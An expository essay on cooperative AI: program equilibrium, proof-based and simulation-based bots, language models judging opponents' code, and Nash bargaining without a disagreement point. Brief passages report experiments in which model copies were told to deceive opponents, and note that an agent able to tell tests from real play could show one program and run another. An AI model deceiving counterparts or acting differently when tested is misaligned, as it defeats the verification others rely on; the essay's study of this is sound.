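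Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, describe two charitable funds that each have $10,000 left to give away. Each fund values a dollar spent on fighting global warming at 2 units and a dollar spent on cleaning its own town's streets at 3. Suppose that neither cares about the other's town. The table shows how much better a fund does than its worst result, in tens of thousands of units.

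| | Other fund gives to the climate | Other fund cleans its own streets |
|---|---|---|
| Gives to the climate (cooperates) | 2 | 0 |
| Cleans its own streets (defects) | 3 | 1 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each fund gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does. So both defect and get 1 each, although they would get 2 each if both cooperated. Reputation can't help them because this is their last donation.

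Now suppose that an AI agent runs each fund, that the agents can predict each other, and that both follow the rule "I cooperate if you do". Mutual cooperation is consistent with this rule, but so is mutual defection. If the agents cooperate with probabilities *a* and *b*, the rule gives *a* = *b* for one agent and *b* = *a* for the other, and any two equal probabilities satisfy both equations.

In *Timeless Decision Theory*, the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2009) described an infinite regress. An agent that expects the other to cooperate regardless of what it does would rather defect and take 3. It should cooperate only if the other will cooperate exactly when it does. But the other agent reasons the same way, so each agent's condition refers to the other's. Yudkowsky could handle cases where the other party responds only to one's own choice, such as a driver who rescues a stranded traveller after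 predicting that the traveller will pay. When each side's choice depends on how the other's choice depends on its own, he could stop the regress only "in the special case of predictable symmetry". Two agents that know they are using the same reasoning on the same problem can expect to reach the same conclusion, so they only have to compare the 2 each gets if both cooperate with the 1 each gets if both defect.

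Philosophers disagree about whether this argument is valid. Under evidential decision theory, an agent should cooperate with its copy, because its cooperation is evidence that the copy will cooperate too. Under causal decision theory, it should defect, because its choice doesn't cause the copy's choice and defecting gains 1 whatever the copy does. Symmetry is also little help to a buyer and a seller, who face different choices.

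### How much the first step matters

Economists study chains of mutual reasoning with a guessing game. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. In the level-*k* model of this game, a level-0 player picks at random, which gives an average of 50. A level-1 player expects the others to be at level 0 and picks 33. A level-2 player expects level-1 players and picks 22. After *k* steps, the number is

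50 × (2/3)ᵏ

The numbers fall towards 0, the only number that is two thirds of itself. If it is common knowledge that all the players are rational and want to win, they should all pick 0. Any starting point leads to 0, so the assumption about level 0 matters only because real players stop after a few steps.

In Rosemarie Nagel's 1995 experiments, the average first guess was about 37, and many people picked numbers near 33 or 22. The winning number, two-thirds of the average, was therefore about 24, and a player who reasoned all the way to 0 lost. To win, a player has to know where the others start and how many steps they take. Suppose the others start from 100 and take two steps, which brings them to 44. The winning number is then about 30, but a player who expects them to start from 50 and take two steps will pick 15.

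The funds can't solve their problem by thinking for longer. If the agent at each higher level copies the one below, they all cooperate or all defect, depending on what the level-0 agent does. In the guessing game, by contrast, the effect of the first step fades as the number of levels grows.

### Messages that may not arrive

In 1989 the economist Ariel Rubinstein described an "electronic mail game" in which agents cannot settle the matter by exchanging messages, even though they want the same thing.

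In a simplified version, two agents can each invest in a joint project. Each gains 1 if both invest and conditions are good. An agent that invests alone, or when conditions are bad, loses 2. An agent that doesn't invest gets 0. Investing in good conditions is therefore worthwhile only if the agent thinks the other is at least two thirds likely to invest.

Conditions are good half the time, and only the first agent can see them. When they are good, the first agent's computer sends a message to the second agent's computer. Each computer automatically acknowledges every message it receives, including acknowledgements. One message in a hundred fails to arrive, which ends the exchange. On average, the computers send 100 messages before that happens.

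An agent that has received dozens of acknowledgements knows that conditions are good, knows that the other knows, and so on through dozens of levels. Yet neither agent should ever invest:

1. If the second agent has received nothing, conditions are 99 per cent likely to be bad, so it doesn't invest.
2. Suppose the first agent has sent a message and heard nothing back. Either its message or the reply went missing. The message had to travel first, so it is slightly more likely to be the one that failed, with a probability of 50.25 per cent. In that case the second agent has received nothing and won't invest. The chance that it will invest is at most 49.75 per cent, which is too low.
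3. Suppose the second agent has received one message but no answer to its reply. By the same calculation, the first agent probably never got the reply. The second agent therefore doesn't invest either, and the argument continues in this way through any number of messages.

This chain has a base case, the agent that has heard nothing, and that agent's caution carries over to every later step. Rubinstein himself found the result paradoxical, because it seems natural to go ahead after a long exchange.

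In the same year, Dov Monderer and Dov Samet published a weaker standard than common knowledge. A fact is common *p*-belief if everyone thinks it at least *p* likely, everyone thinks it at least *p* likely that everyone thinks so, and so on without end. They showed that common *p*-belief can replace common knowledge for many purposes when *p* is close enough to 1. The investors need common belief of two thirds, but with automatic replies it never exceeds 49.75 per cent. If investing alone cost only 0.9 instead of 2, they would need 47 per cent, and both could invest once the first message had arrived.

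Switching off the replies also works. The first agent sends a single message and is 99 per cent sure that it arrived. The second agent, if it gets the message, knows that the first agent sent it. Both can then invest, and the first agent gains 0.97 on average when conditions are good. The agents do better with one message than with a hundred because each reply creates a new doubt about whether it arrived.

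### Programs that check for a copy

Messages wouldn't help the funds much anyway, since each would promise to cooperate no matter what it planned to do. But a fund run by software could publish its code. In a program game, each player submits a program that can read the other players' programs before it acts. Moshe Tennenholtz coined the term "program equilibrium" for the equilibria of these games in 2004, though several earlier writers had similar ideas.

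The simplest cooperative program compares the other program with itself. If the two are identical, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. If both funds submit this program, both get 2. If one fund submits anything else, the other's program defects and the first fund gets at most 1, so neither gains by changing its program. The regress disappears because the program can compare the two texts without predicting what either program will do.

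Tennenholtz showed that programs of this kind can sustain any achievable payoffs, as long as each player gets at least what it could secure if the others tried to minimize its payoff. This resembles the folk theorem for repeated games, but the players meet only once.

However, the programs have to match exactly. In AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, a podcast interview, Oesterheld notes that an extra space would break the match, as would writing "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate". Two funds that wrote such programs independently would probably both defect, even though each meant to cooperate. Conitzer and Oesterheld add that the funds may need different code anyway, because they support different causes.

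In practice, programs have also struggled to learn anything useful from each other's code. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, describes an open tournament in 2013 where arbitrary programs could read each other's code. The top three ignored it and played at random.

### A proof with no first step

A more robust program would base its choice on what the other program will do rather than how it is written. FairBot, which Mihaly Barasz and colleagues presented in 2014, searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. No program can exploit FairBot as long as the rules of proof never lead to a false conclusion.

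It is less obvious what two FairBots will do when they meet. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other does, which seems to require proving that the other has found a proof, and so on. One might expect both to fail to find a proof.

Let *P* be the statement "both programs cooperate". If *P* had a proof, each program would find it and learn that the other cooperates. Both would then cooperate, so *P* would be true. A formal system can carry out this reasoning itself, so it can prove "if *P* has a proof, then *P* is true". That alone doesn't show that *P* has a proof. But Martin Löb showed in 1955 that any standard formal system that can prove this sentence can also prove *P*. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, give the theorem as a formula, where □ means "it is provable that":

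□(□*P* → *P*) → □*P*

The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let *S* be the sentence "if *S* has a proof, then *P* is true".

1. Suppose *S* has a proof. The system can check that proof mechanically, so it can also prove that *S* has a proof. Combining this with *S* gives a proof of *P*.
2. The system already knows that if *P* has a proof, then *P* is true.
3. Steps 1 and 2 together show that if *S* has a proof, then *P* is true. But this is what *S* states, so *S* now has a proof.
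4. By step 1, *P* has a proof too.

Both FairBots can therefore find a proof and cooperate, although neither had to cooperate first. Changing the rule from "I cooperate if you do" to "I cooperate if I can prove that you do" rules out mutual defection, which the first rule allowed. Andrew Critch later showed that the result still holds when the programs search only for proofs up to a maximum length, as long as that maximum is large enough.

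The result depends on what the program does when it finds no proof. A program with the opposite default to FairBot's cooperates unless it can prove that the other program will defect. Two such programs both defect, by Löb's argument with the two actions swapped throughout, even though their rule sounds more generous than FairBot's.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) solves the open problem of what happens when a FairBot meets its mirror image. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other, and turns any proof into another proof of the same length, so the two programs must take opposite actions. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must defect, while its mirror image cooperates and gets 0. Duclaux and colleagues checked the argument with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical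 proofs. Their result covers one formal system, which both programs use.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) warn in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about what a large neural network will do. That would limit the use of FairBot for agents built on language models.

### Simulation with a small chance of stopping

Running another program is easier than proving something about it. But if each fund's program starts by running the other's, the first simulates the second, which simulates the first, and neither finishes.

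Oesterheld's grounded FairBot (2019) avoids this by adding a base case. With a small probability *e*, it cooperates outright. Otherwise it simulates its opponent and copies what the opponent does. When two of these programs meet, each simulation has a chance *e* of being the last in the chain. The last one cooperates, the one above copies it, and so on up to the real programs, so both funds always cooperate. The earlier equations become

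*a* = *e* + (1 − *e*)*b* and *b* = *e* + (1 − *e*)*a*

and their only solution is *a* = *b* = 1. The expected number of program runs is 1/*e* for each fund, or 100 if *e* is 1 per cent.

A fund that always defected against this program would meet cooperation with probability *e*, and would get

3*e* + 1 × (1 − *e*) = 1 + 2*e*

When *e* is 1 per cent, always defecting earns 1.02, compared with 2 for cooperating. Defecting only some of the time doesn't help either. Each defection raises the payoff by 1, but the other program copies it with probability 1 − *e*, which lowers the payoff by 2. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium as long as *e* is at most one half. Here, 1 − *e* plays the same role as the discount factor in a repeated game.

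But the funds may choose different base cases. Suppose fund A's program cooperates outright with probability *e*, while fund B's defects outright with the same probability. The equations are then *a* = *e* + (1 − *e*)*b* and *b* = (1 − *e*)*a*, which give

*a* = 1/(2 − *e*) and *b* = (1 − *e*)/(2 − *e*)

At 1 per cent, these are 50.25 and 49.75 per cent, the same as in the email game. In both cases, the chain has a 1 per cent chance of ending at each step, so it is about equally likely to end with either agent.

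| A's program | B's program | A cooperates | B cooperates | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts from cooperation | Starts from cooperation | 100% | 100% | 2 | 2 |
| Starts from cooperation | Starts from defection | 50.25% | 49.75% | 1.49 | 1.51 |
| Starts from defection | Starts from defection | 0% | 0% | 1 | 1 |
| Always cooperates | Starts from defection | 100% | 99% | 1.98 | 2.01 |

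These are calculations from the example, not published results. They show how much the outcome can depend on a line of code that runs 1 per cent of the time. They also give a reason for optimism, because two programs that both start from defection are not in equilibrium. Either fund could nearly double its payoff by switching to a program that always cooperates, so two designers who understood this would have little reason to choose defection as the base case.

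The funds don't need to use the same method, either. Oesterheld showed in 2022 that a grounded FairBot and one that searches for proofs can cooperate with each other in equilibrium. The funds do need to agree on what counts as cooperation. This is easy when there are two actions, but Oesterheld says in the AXRP interview that it is less clear how a program should respond to an opponent that cooperates in slightly the wrong way. He also says that researchers have no formal definition of the robustness they want from such programs.

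Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, studied a device that simulates both agents together and shows them the result before they act. A single simulation does not change the outcome. Agents that have watched it know they are in the real game, where their choice can no longer affect what the other does, so they defect. But if the simulated agents can also watch a simulation, and so on until the device refuses a request, which it does 1 per cent of the time, no agent can tell whether it is real or simulated. An agent that defects is probably in a simulation, where defecting gains it nothing and may lead the real opponent to defect.

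Kovarik and colleagues prove that this game is equivalent to an infinitely repeated one, so it has cooperative equilibria but also unfair ones. For example, one agent could insist that whenever the number of simulations is divisible by 10, it defects while the other cooperates. Agents might race to commit to such demands first.

### Three or more players

Grounded simulation may never stop when a program has two opponents to simulate, because each simulation can start two more. If *e* is 1 per cent, the chance that it ever stops is only about 1 per cent, according to a bound that Cooper and colleagues derive.

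A program could instead simulate one randomly chosen opponent. This works if the program can respond to a defection by punishing everybody. It fails if the program needs to punish only the culprit, because a simulated opponent that defects may be punishing someone else.

Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers. Each program finds the first number below *e* and uses its position in the list as the current round of an imaginary repeated game. In the first round, it acts without simulating anybody. In any later round, it runs every program on a shortened copy of the list to work out what each would have done in the earlier rounds, then responds to the whole history. All the simulations stop together because they use the same list. The programs also have to save their results, because otherwise the expected running time can be infinite.

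Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for any number of players whose programs share such a list. The programs can sustain any achievable payoffs that give each player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it. They use the random numbers only to agree on where the chain of reasoning starts. The numbers contain no information about the world or anyone's intentions.

Simulation can do less without a shared list. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, three pirates divide 30 gold pieces. If they all cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects alone gets 14 and the others get nothing. If two pirates hire lawyers, each pirate gets 9 whatever the third does, but a single lawyer can't stop a defector.

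Suppose the first pirate's program defects three quarters of the time. The other two programs can each detect this at most three quarters of the time, and without shared random numbers they do so independently. So they both hire lawyers only 56 per cent of the time, and the first pirate gets 10.75 on average. If they respond by defecting instead, the first pirate still gets about 10.66. Both are better than 10, so the pirates can't sustain full cooperation in this way.

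Cooper and colleagues prove that no other program that learns about its opponents only by simulating them can solve the pirates' problem, unless it uses a trick such as running forever. Tennenholtz's copy-matching programs could solve it, but only if the pirates agreed on the exact code. Independent random numbers are enough in games where each player's action changes everyone's payoff by a fixed amount, as with the two funds.

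### Language models as readers of code

A language model might be able to judge what a program will do without proving anything or running it. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time, and 84 per cent when the researchers replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings.

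Accuracy at this level could be enough for the two funds to cooperate. Suppose each cooperates if its model judges the other's program to be cooperative. If the models judge both cooperative and uncooperative programs correctly 88 per cent of the time, two such funds each cooperate 88 per cent of the time and get 1.88 on average. A fund that always defected would get 1.24, because the other fund would cooperate with it only 12 per cent of the time. Always defecting gives the lower average as long as the models are right more than about 67 per cent of the time. However, nobody wrote the programs in the test to mislead a reader, and predicting how they treat an unconditional cooperator involves no regress. A fund's model would have to predict a program that depends on that model's own prediction.

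Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had copies of Kimi K2, a Chinese open model, write programs that played against each other. After every ten-round game, each copy saw its opponent's code and rewrote its own program. The programs read their opponents' code most in the first game and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler and mostly settled on variants of tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. That opening move is the base case in each game, so these programs had little need to read code to resolve the regress.

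The models' instructions also affected the results. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some copies to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and others to use deception where it helped. They calculated which type would spread if more successful types became more common. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, either the honest or the deceptive type could take over, depending on the starting mix. In a more complicated coin-collecting game, the type told only to maximise its payoff always took over.

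Lin and colleagues had a language model write a program as the best response to an opponent's code, then improve that program using the payoffs and error reports from test games. They report that this worked in several simple coordination games and in a task where agents gather food together. Each round of improvement treats the opponent's current program as fixed, so the first program is a base case, much like a level-0 player in the guessing game.

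Glass tested the regress more directly, using written strategies instead of code. In his game, one player has 60 units and either shares them equally or takes them all, after seeing the other player's strategy. Claude Opus 4.6 read both strategies and decided what the first player's strategy required. One of the nine strategies, Mirror, was to share if and only if the other player would share with it. When Mirror met itself, sharing and taking both fitted the rule, and the model chose sharing. Glass points out that this choice reflects the model's tendency rather than the strategy itself.

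Other models seem to have the same tendency. Glass had GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 judge all 81 pairings again, and they agreed with Claude Opus 4.6 on 79 and 78 of them. None of the disagreements involved Mirror, which also finished first in the tournament, narrowly ahead of a strategy that punishes anyone who shares with exploiters. But the payoffs favoured cooperation, since an agent gained about five times as much from receiving a share as it lost by giving one. All nine strategies were short and plainly worded, which made them easier to judge than an opponent trying to deceive would be.

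Some of Glass's strategies contain their own base case and don't depend on the judge's habits. One checks whether copies of the other player's strategy would cooperate with each other. Another, Chivalry, which finished third, treats the other player as that player would treat someone who always shares.

All these experiments guarantee that the code or text an agent shows determines its action. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to its opponent but takes whatever action the player prefers, the equilibrium outcomes are exactly those of the ordinary game, so the funds defect again. For example, a fund that can test the other's agent only on sample cases can't rely on the results if the agent can tell a test from a real donation. Reading code can replace checking the outcome, but someone still has to verify that the code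 shown is the code that runs.

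## What happens to bargaining when there is no disagreement point?

Two programs that can read each other's code can sustain many divisions of what they gain by cooperating, but they still have to settle on one. The standard way to choose, from the mathematician John Nash, depends on what each side would get if they failed to agree.

### Nash's solution

In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) considered two people who can work together for mutual benefit in more than one way. He assumed that they are highly rational, equally good at bargaining, and fully aware of each other's preferences.

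He measured payoffs in utility, a number based on how an agent chooses between gambles. If the agent is indifferent between a certain outcome and an even chance of a better or a worse one, the certain outcome's utility is halfway between the utilities of the other two. As with a temperature scale, the zero and unit are arbitrary.

Nash's solution rests on four axioms:

- Efficiency: no other available agreement would make one agent better off without hurting the other.
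- Symmetry: if swapping the two agents leaves the problem unchanged, they get the same.
- Scale invariance: changing the zero or the unit of an agent's utility scale doesn't change the agreement.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some agreements become unavailable, but the chosen one is still available and the disagreement point is the same, the agents still choose it.

Nash proved that only one rule satisfies all four. If *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the agents' utilities from an agreement, and *d*₁ and *d*₂ are their utilities at the disagreement point (their fallbacks), the agents choose the agreement that maximises

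(*u*₁ − *d*₁)(*u*₂ − *d*₂)

To see why, set both fallbacks to zero and choose units that put the agreement with the largest product at (1, 1). No available agreement can then have a total above 2. If one did, a lottery that usually gave (1, 1) and occasionally that agreement would have a product above 1. All agreements therefore fit inside a large square that is symmetric between the agents and has one side along the line where the total is 2. If everything in the square were available, efficiency and symmetry would require (1, 1). Since (1, 1) is also available in the original problem, independence requires it there too.

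Suppose two agents can divide 100, and utility is the amount each receives. With fallbacks of (0, 0), the product of their gains over their fallbacks is largest when each gets 50. With fallbacks of (40, 0), it is largest at 70 and 30, because the agents split the remaining 60 equally. In general, with fallbacks of (*d*₁, *d*₂), agent 1 gets (100 + *d*₁ − *d*₂)/2, so raising an agent's fallback by one unit raises its share by half a unit.

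Without money, the agents may gain different amounts. In Nash's example, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 on his scale and Jack gains 5 on his, but this doesn't mean that Bill did better. Doubling all of Jack's numbers would double the product of their gains for every deal, so the same deal would still have the largest product.

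In this theory, the disagreement point is both the outcome if talks fail and the zero from which each agent measures its gains. *Rational Bargaining*, a paper from September 2026, still sets the disagreement point to zero before stating its axioms.

### Problems without a fallback

Sometimes agents have no disagreement point. *Collective choice with endogenous reference outcome* (Vartiainen, 2007) describes two roommates in the only available apartment in town who are negotiating rules for cleaning, cooking, music and guests. If they don't agree, they will still live together, and their behaviour will settle into one of many equilibria, but nothing in the problem determines which one. The next section covers a different case, in which each side has its own view of the fallback.

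*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) considers agents that choose a compromise based on their beliefs about one another, without bargaining, so there are no talks that could fail. One substitute for the disagreement point is the equilibrium the agents would reach without cooperating. Another is the threat point, which comes from a game where each agent picks a disagreement action to improve its bargaining position. With the threat point, the Nash bargaining solution can produce a worse result than an ordinary equilibrium.

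Some models leave out the disagreement point but still have a default outcome that serves as one. In *An Ordinal Bargaining Solution with Fixed-Point Property* (2014), the agents bargain over lists of demands, and an empty agreement counts as a disagreement.

### Computing a reference from the options

If the agents have no fallback, they could measure gains from a point they compute from the available agreements. William Thomson introduced the general idea of a reference function, a rule that assigns such a point to each bargaining problem. *A Class of Solution to Bargaining Problems* (Thomson, 1978) showed that generalising Nash's independence axiom while keeping his other three axioms produces a class of solutions. In its most general form, however, the new axiom is incompatible with choosing a single agreement.

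For example, suppose two agents must divide 100 hours of computer time and can't pay each other. An hour is worth 1 to agent 1 and 0.5 to agent 2, so agent 1 can get at most 100 and agent 2 at most 50. If they use every hour, the possible payoffs form a straight line from (100, 0) to (0, 50).

*Reference functions and solutions to bargaining problems with and without claims* (Gerber, 2005) discusses several possible references, including the point of minimal expectations, which gives each agent the least it could get from any efficient agreement. Gerber first excludes agreements worse than the fallback, but here there is no fallback. In the example, the point of minimal expectations is (0, 0), and maximising Nash's product from there gives each agent 50 hours, with payoffs of (50, 25).

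Another possible reference is the utopia point, where each agent gets the most it could get from any split. Here that is (100, 50), which no split of the hours can achieve. The agents could agree to fall short of it by equal amounts. If agent 1 gets 67 hours and agent 2 gets 33, the payoffs are about (66.7, 16.7), and each falls short by 33.3. If they equalise their gains from (0, 0) instead, agent 1 gets 33 hours and agent 2 gets 67, and both have payoffs of about 33.3. Both rules require the agents to treat a unit of utility as equally important for each of them, which Nash's solution doesn't.

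The choice between equal gains and equal sacrifices can be worth a lot of money. In *A Perspective-Invariant Approach to Nash Bargaining*, Nalebuff recalls negotiating with a company 2,000 times the size of his own over a saving of $5 million. The larger company said money mattered less to it, so it needed 80 per cent of the saving for both sides to gain equally. Nalebuff's side replied that if money mattered so little to the larger company, it could easily give up 80 per cent. Experiments don't settle which people prefer. In one that Nalebuff cites, agreements were closer to equal sacrifices, while in another most were close to equal gains.

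A reference can also come from the agents' history. *Resolving a Conflict Situation with a Reference Outcome* (Gupta and Livne, 1988) keeps the conflict outcome but adds a reference outcome that is better for both agents and still leaves room for improvement. Both agents accept that the settlement should improve on this reference. Suppose last year's contract gave 60 to agent 1 and 20 to agent 2, and they now have 100 to divide. Agent 1 should then get between 60 and 80, even if a breakdown would leave both with nothing.

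*Extending the Nash Solution to Choice Problems with Reference Points* (Sudhölter and Zarzuelo, 2012) extends Nash's solution to cases where the reference point isn't achievable. For example, if two creditors claim 90 and 50 from a fund of 100, they are 40 short. The extended solution divides the shortfall equally, so they get 70 and 30.

### Choosing the reference together with the settlement

Vartiainen avoids choosing a reference function in advance. His rule looks at every pair of feasible outcomes, a settlement *s* and a reference *r* that is no better for either agent, and picks the pair that maximises

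(*s*₁ − *r*₁)(*s*₂ − *r*₂)

The settlement is Nash's solution for the reference, and the reference is the outcome from which the agents' gains in reaching that settlement have the largest product. Vartiainen proves that only this rule satisfies Nash's four axioms when they are adapted to cover both the settlement and the reference. Under his independence axiom, for example, removing options changes neither one as long as both remain available.

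If the agents in the computer example can leave hours unused, the rule gives a reference of (0, 0) and a settlement of (50, 25), where the product of their gains is 1,250. Any other reference would start at least one agent above zero, leaving less to gain.

Now suppose that every hour must be used. Moving from one split to another always helps one agent and hurts the other, so no split can serve as a reference for a different one. The formula could only pair each split with itself, which gives a product of zero. Vartiainen's rule gives no answer here because he considers only problems in which some feasible outcome is strictly better for both agents than another.

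Allowing a little waste satisfies this condition but hardly helps. If the agents must use at least 99 of the 100 hours, the rule's best pair is a split of 99 hours and a split that gives each agent half an hour more. Any split of the 99 hours works, so agent 1 could end up with anything from 0.5 to 99.5 hours. If they must use at least 40 hours, the range narrows to 30 to 70. The rule gives the single answer of 50 only if the agents can waste all 100 hours.

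The settlement can also depend on an outcome that neither agent would choose. Suppose the agents are again dividing 100, with utility equal to the amount received, and the worst outcome for both is getting nothing. Vartiainen's rule gives each 50. If a feud that would leave agent 1 with 0 and agent 2 with −40 is also possible, the feud becomes the reference, and the rule gives agent 1 70 and agent 2 30.

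That would make sense if failed talks led to the feud. Vartiainen describes the reference as the outcome without cooperation, and criticises work on arbitration for not explaining why a chosen disagreement point would occur. His axioms determine a reference, but they don't explain why the roommates would end up there either.

### Rescaling and adding

Relative utilitarianism rescales each agent's utility so that its worst outcome counts as 0 and its best as 1, then chooses the agreement with the highest total. Nalebuff studies problems with a fallback and sets each agent's zero at the fallback. Without a fallback, the agents could set each agent's zero at its worst feasible outcome.

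In the computer example, this rule doesn't favour any efficient split over another. If agent 1 gets *h* hours, its rescaled utility is *h*/100 and agent 2's is 1 − *h*/100, so the sum is always 1. Nalebuff breaks such ties by choosing the split closest to equal rescaled utilities, which is 50 hours each. But this adds a principle of equality that isn't part of the sum.

When the line is bent, relative utilitarianism can give a definite answer. In Nalebuff's example, Abe and Bea divide one serving of broccoli, and neither gets any unless they agree. Bea would like all of it, while Abe wants only two thirds. Abe's utility therefore rises at a rate of 1.5 per serving until he has two thirds, while Bea's rises at a rate of 1.

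| Rule | Abe's share | Bea's share | Abe's utility | Bea's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative utilitarianism | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Nash's axioms, measuring gains | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 2/5 | 3/5 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Nash's axioms, measuring sacrifices | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each agent the same fraction of the most it could gain. In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) showed that it is the only solution satisfying another set of four axioms. Nalebuff explains that these axioms replace independence with monotonicity. In his version, adding options shouldn't make either agent worse off if the fallback and each agent's best possible outcome stay the same.

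In the table's last row, Abe and Bea apply Nash's axioms to what each gives up compared with their ideal. This divides the same broccoli differently from applying the axioms to gains, even though their preferences haven't changed. Nalebuff wants a rule that gives the same division either way, as relative utilitarianism and Kalai–Smorodinsky do. Under his modified axioms, any such rule must lie between those two.

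The usual objection to relative utilitarianism is that an outcome nobody wants can change the choice by changing the scale. Suppose two agents are choosing between plans X and Y, and a third plan, the worst available, is worth 0 to both.

| Plan | Agent 1's utility | Agent 2's utility | Rescaled total | Rescaled total if a worse plan is possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 5 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
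| Y | 6 | 10 | 1.60 | 1.60 |

They should choose Y. Adding a terrible plan, worth 0 to agent 1 and −10 to agent 2, changes the choice to X. This happens because agent 2's scale now runs from −10 to 10, which halves the weight of its preference for Y over X.

Nalebuff replies that the zero isn't arbitrary in bargaining, because it is what the agents will get without a deal. This is a good defence when the agents have a disagreement point, but the roommates don't have one.

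### Taking turns to make offers

Agents can also do without an agreed reference if they have an agreed procedure. In 1982 Rubinstein analysed a procedure in which two agents take turns proposing a division, and an agent that rejects an offer makes the next one. Each round of delay multiplies the value of any agreement by the discount factor *d* (without a subscript).

Let *v* be the share that an agent gets when it is its turn to propose. An agent that rejects an offer will get *v* in the next round, which is worth *dv* now. The proposer therefore offers exactly *dv* and keeps the rest:

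*v* = 1 − *dv*, so *v* = 1/(1 + *d*)

At a discount factor of 0.9, the first proposer gets 52.6 per cent and the other agent gets 47.4. At 0.99, the split is 50.25 to 49.75. The agents agree at once, because both can foresee what would happen if they waited.

This reasoning works even though there is no last round to start from. The agents can guess what the proposer would get in some distant round and work backwards, with each step multiplying any error in the guess by −*d*. If the discount factor *d* is 0.9, then after 50 steps even the largest possible error changes the first proposer's share by only about half a percentage point. Without discounting, *d* would be 1 and the error would never shrink.

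The procedure works on the computer example even if every hour must be used, provided no one can use the computer until the agents agree. If both agents have a discount factor of 0.9, agent 1 gets 52.6 hours if it proposes first and 47.4 if it doesn't. The agents don't have to compare utilities with each other, since each only compares a share now with its own share later. If agent 2 is less patient, with a discount factor of 0.8, agent 1 gets 71 hours if it proposes first and 64 if it doesn't.

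In Rubinstein's procedure, what the agents receive while they are arguing still acts like Nash's disagreement point. In the basic version they receive nothing, so endless delay would give (0, 0). As the time between offers shrinks, the discount factor *d* approaches 1 and the result approaches Nash's solution with (0, 0) as the disagreement point.

The effect of an alternative worth 40 therefore depends on when the agent gets the money. The table shows how the agents divide 100 when offers follow each other quickly.

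| Agent 1's alternative | Agent 1 gets | Agent 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
| Income during the talks, worth 40 if they never end | 70 | 30 |
| An outside option worth 40, available only if it leaves | 50 | 50 |
| An outside option worth 60, available only if it leaves | 60 | 40 |

Income during the talks makes delay less painful for agent 1, so it improves agent 1's position in every round. An outside option of 40 has no effect, because agent 1 can get 50 by staying. An outside option of 60 makes leaving credible, but agent 2 only needs to match it. An agent that used its outside option of 40 as the disagreement point in Nash's formula would expect 70 but get 50.

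### A procedure that always ends in a choice

Some bargaining procedures don't depend on what happens during a delay. *Compromise by "Multimatum"* (Echenique and Núñez, 2026) proposes one for two agents choosing a common policy. Agent 1 offers a set of options. Agent 2 either picks one of them or rejects the set and offers another at least as large. Agent 1 must then pick from the second set, so the game always produces an outcome.

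In the computer example, suppose the agents must use every hour. If agent 1 offers only splits that give it 60 to 100 hours, agent 2 rejects them and offers an equally wide range, from 0 to 40 hours for agent 1, which then has to settle for 40. Agent 1 does better to offer splits that give it 50 to 100 hours, because agent 2 then picks the even split.

Echenique and Núñez measure an option's value to an agent by the share of all options that the agent likes no better than that one. A compromise is an option that makes the lower of the two agents' values as high as possible. They prove that, under certain conditions, their procedure always leads to a compromise when both agents play well. An arbitrator can enforce the procedure without knowing what either agent wants.

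However, the agents need a common way to measure sets of options. Suppose a buyer and a courier are negotiating how long a 90-kilometre delivery will take, from one to nine hours. The buyer wants it fast and the courier wants it slow. If they measure the options by time, the compromise is five hours. If they measure them by speed, from 10 to 90 kilometres an hour, the compromise is 50 kilometres an hour, which takes 1.8 hours. They know all the facts, but they can't run the procedure until they agree on how to measure the options.

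### Which axiom has to go

In *Reference functions and possibility theorems for cardinal social choice problems*, Conley, McLean and Wilkie (1996) adapted three sets of axioms to problems without a disagreement point: Nash's, Kalai and Smorodinsky's, and those of a third approach. For each set, they found that no rule could satisfy all the axioms.

A small example shows how Nash's axioms conflict. Two agents can share up to 100, and nobody knows what will happen if they don't agree. Efficiency and symmetry give each 50. Then a new law requires any agreement to give agent 1 at least 40. An even split is still allowed, so independence requires them to keep it. But suppose agent 1 counts only what it gets above 40. The problem is then symmetric again, with 60 to divide, so each should get 30. In the original units, agent 1 gets 70 and agent 2 gets 30. Under scale invariance, moving agent 1's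 zero shouldn't change the agreement, but the two arguments lead to different agreements.

A disagreement point resolves this conflict. If agent 1 would receive 40 even without an agreement, its fallback has changed, so independence doesn't apply and the right answer is 70 and 30. If it would receive nothing, the fallback is still (0, 0), and moving agent 1's zero changes it to (−40, 0). The problem is then not symmetric, so the right answer is 50 each.

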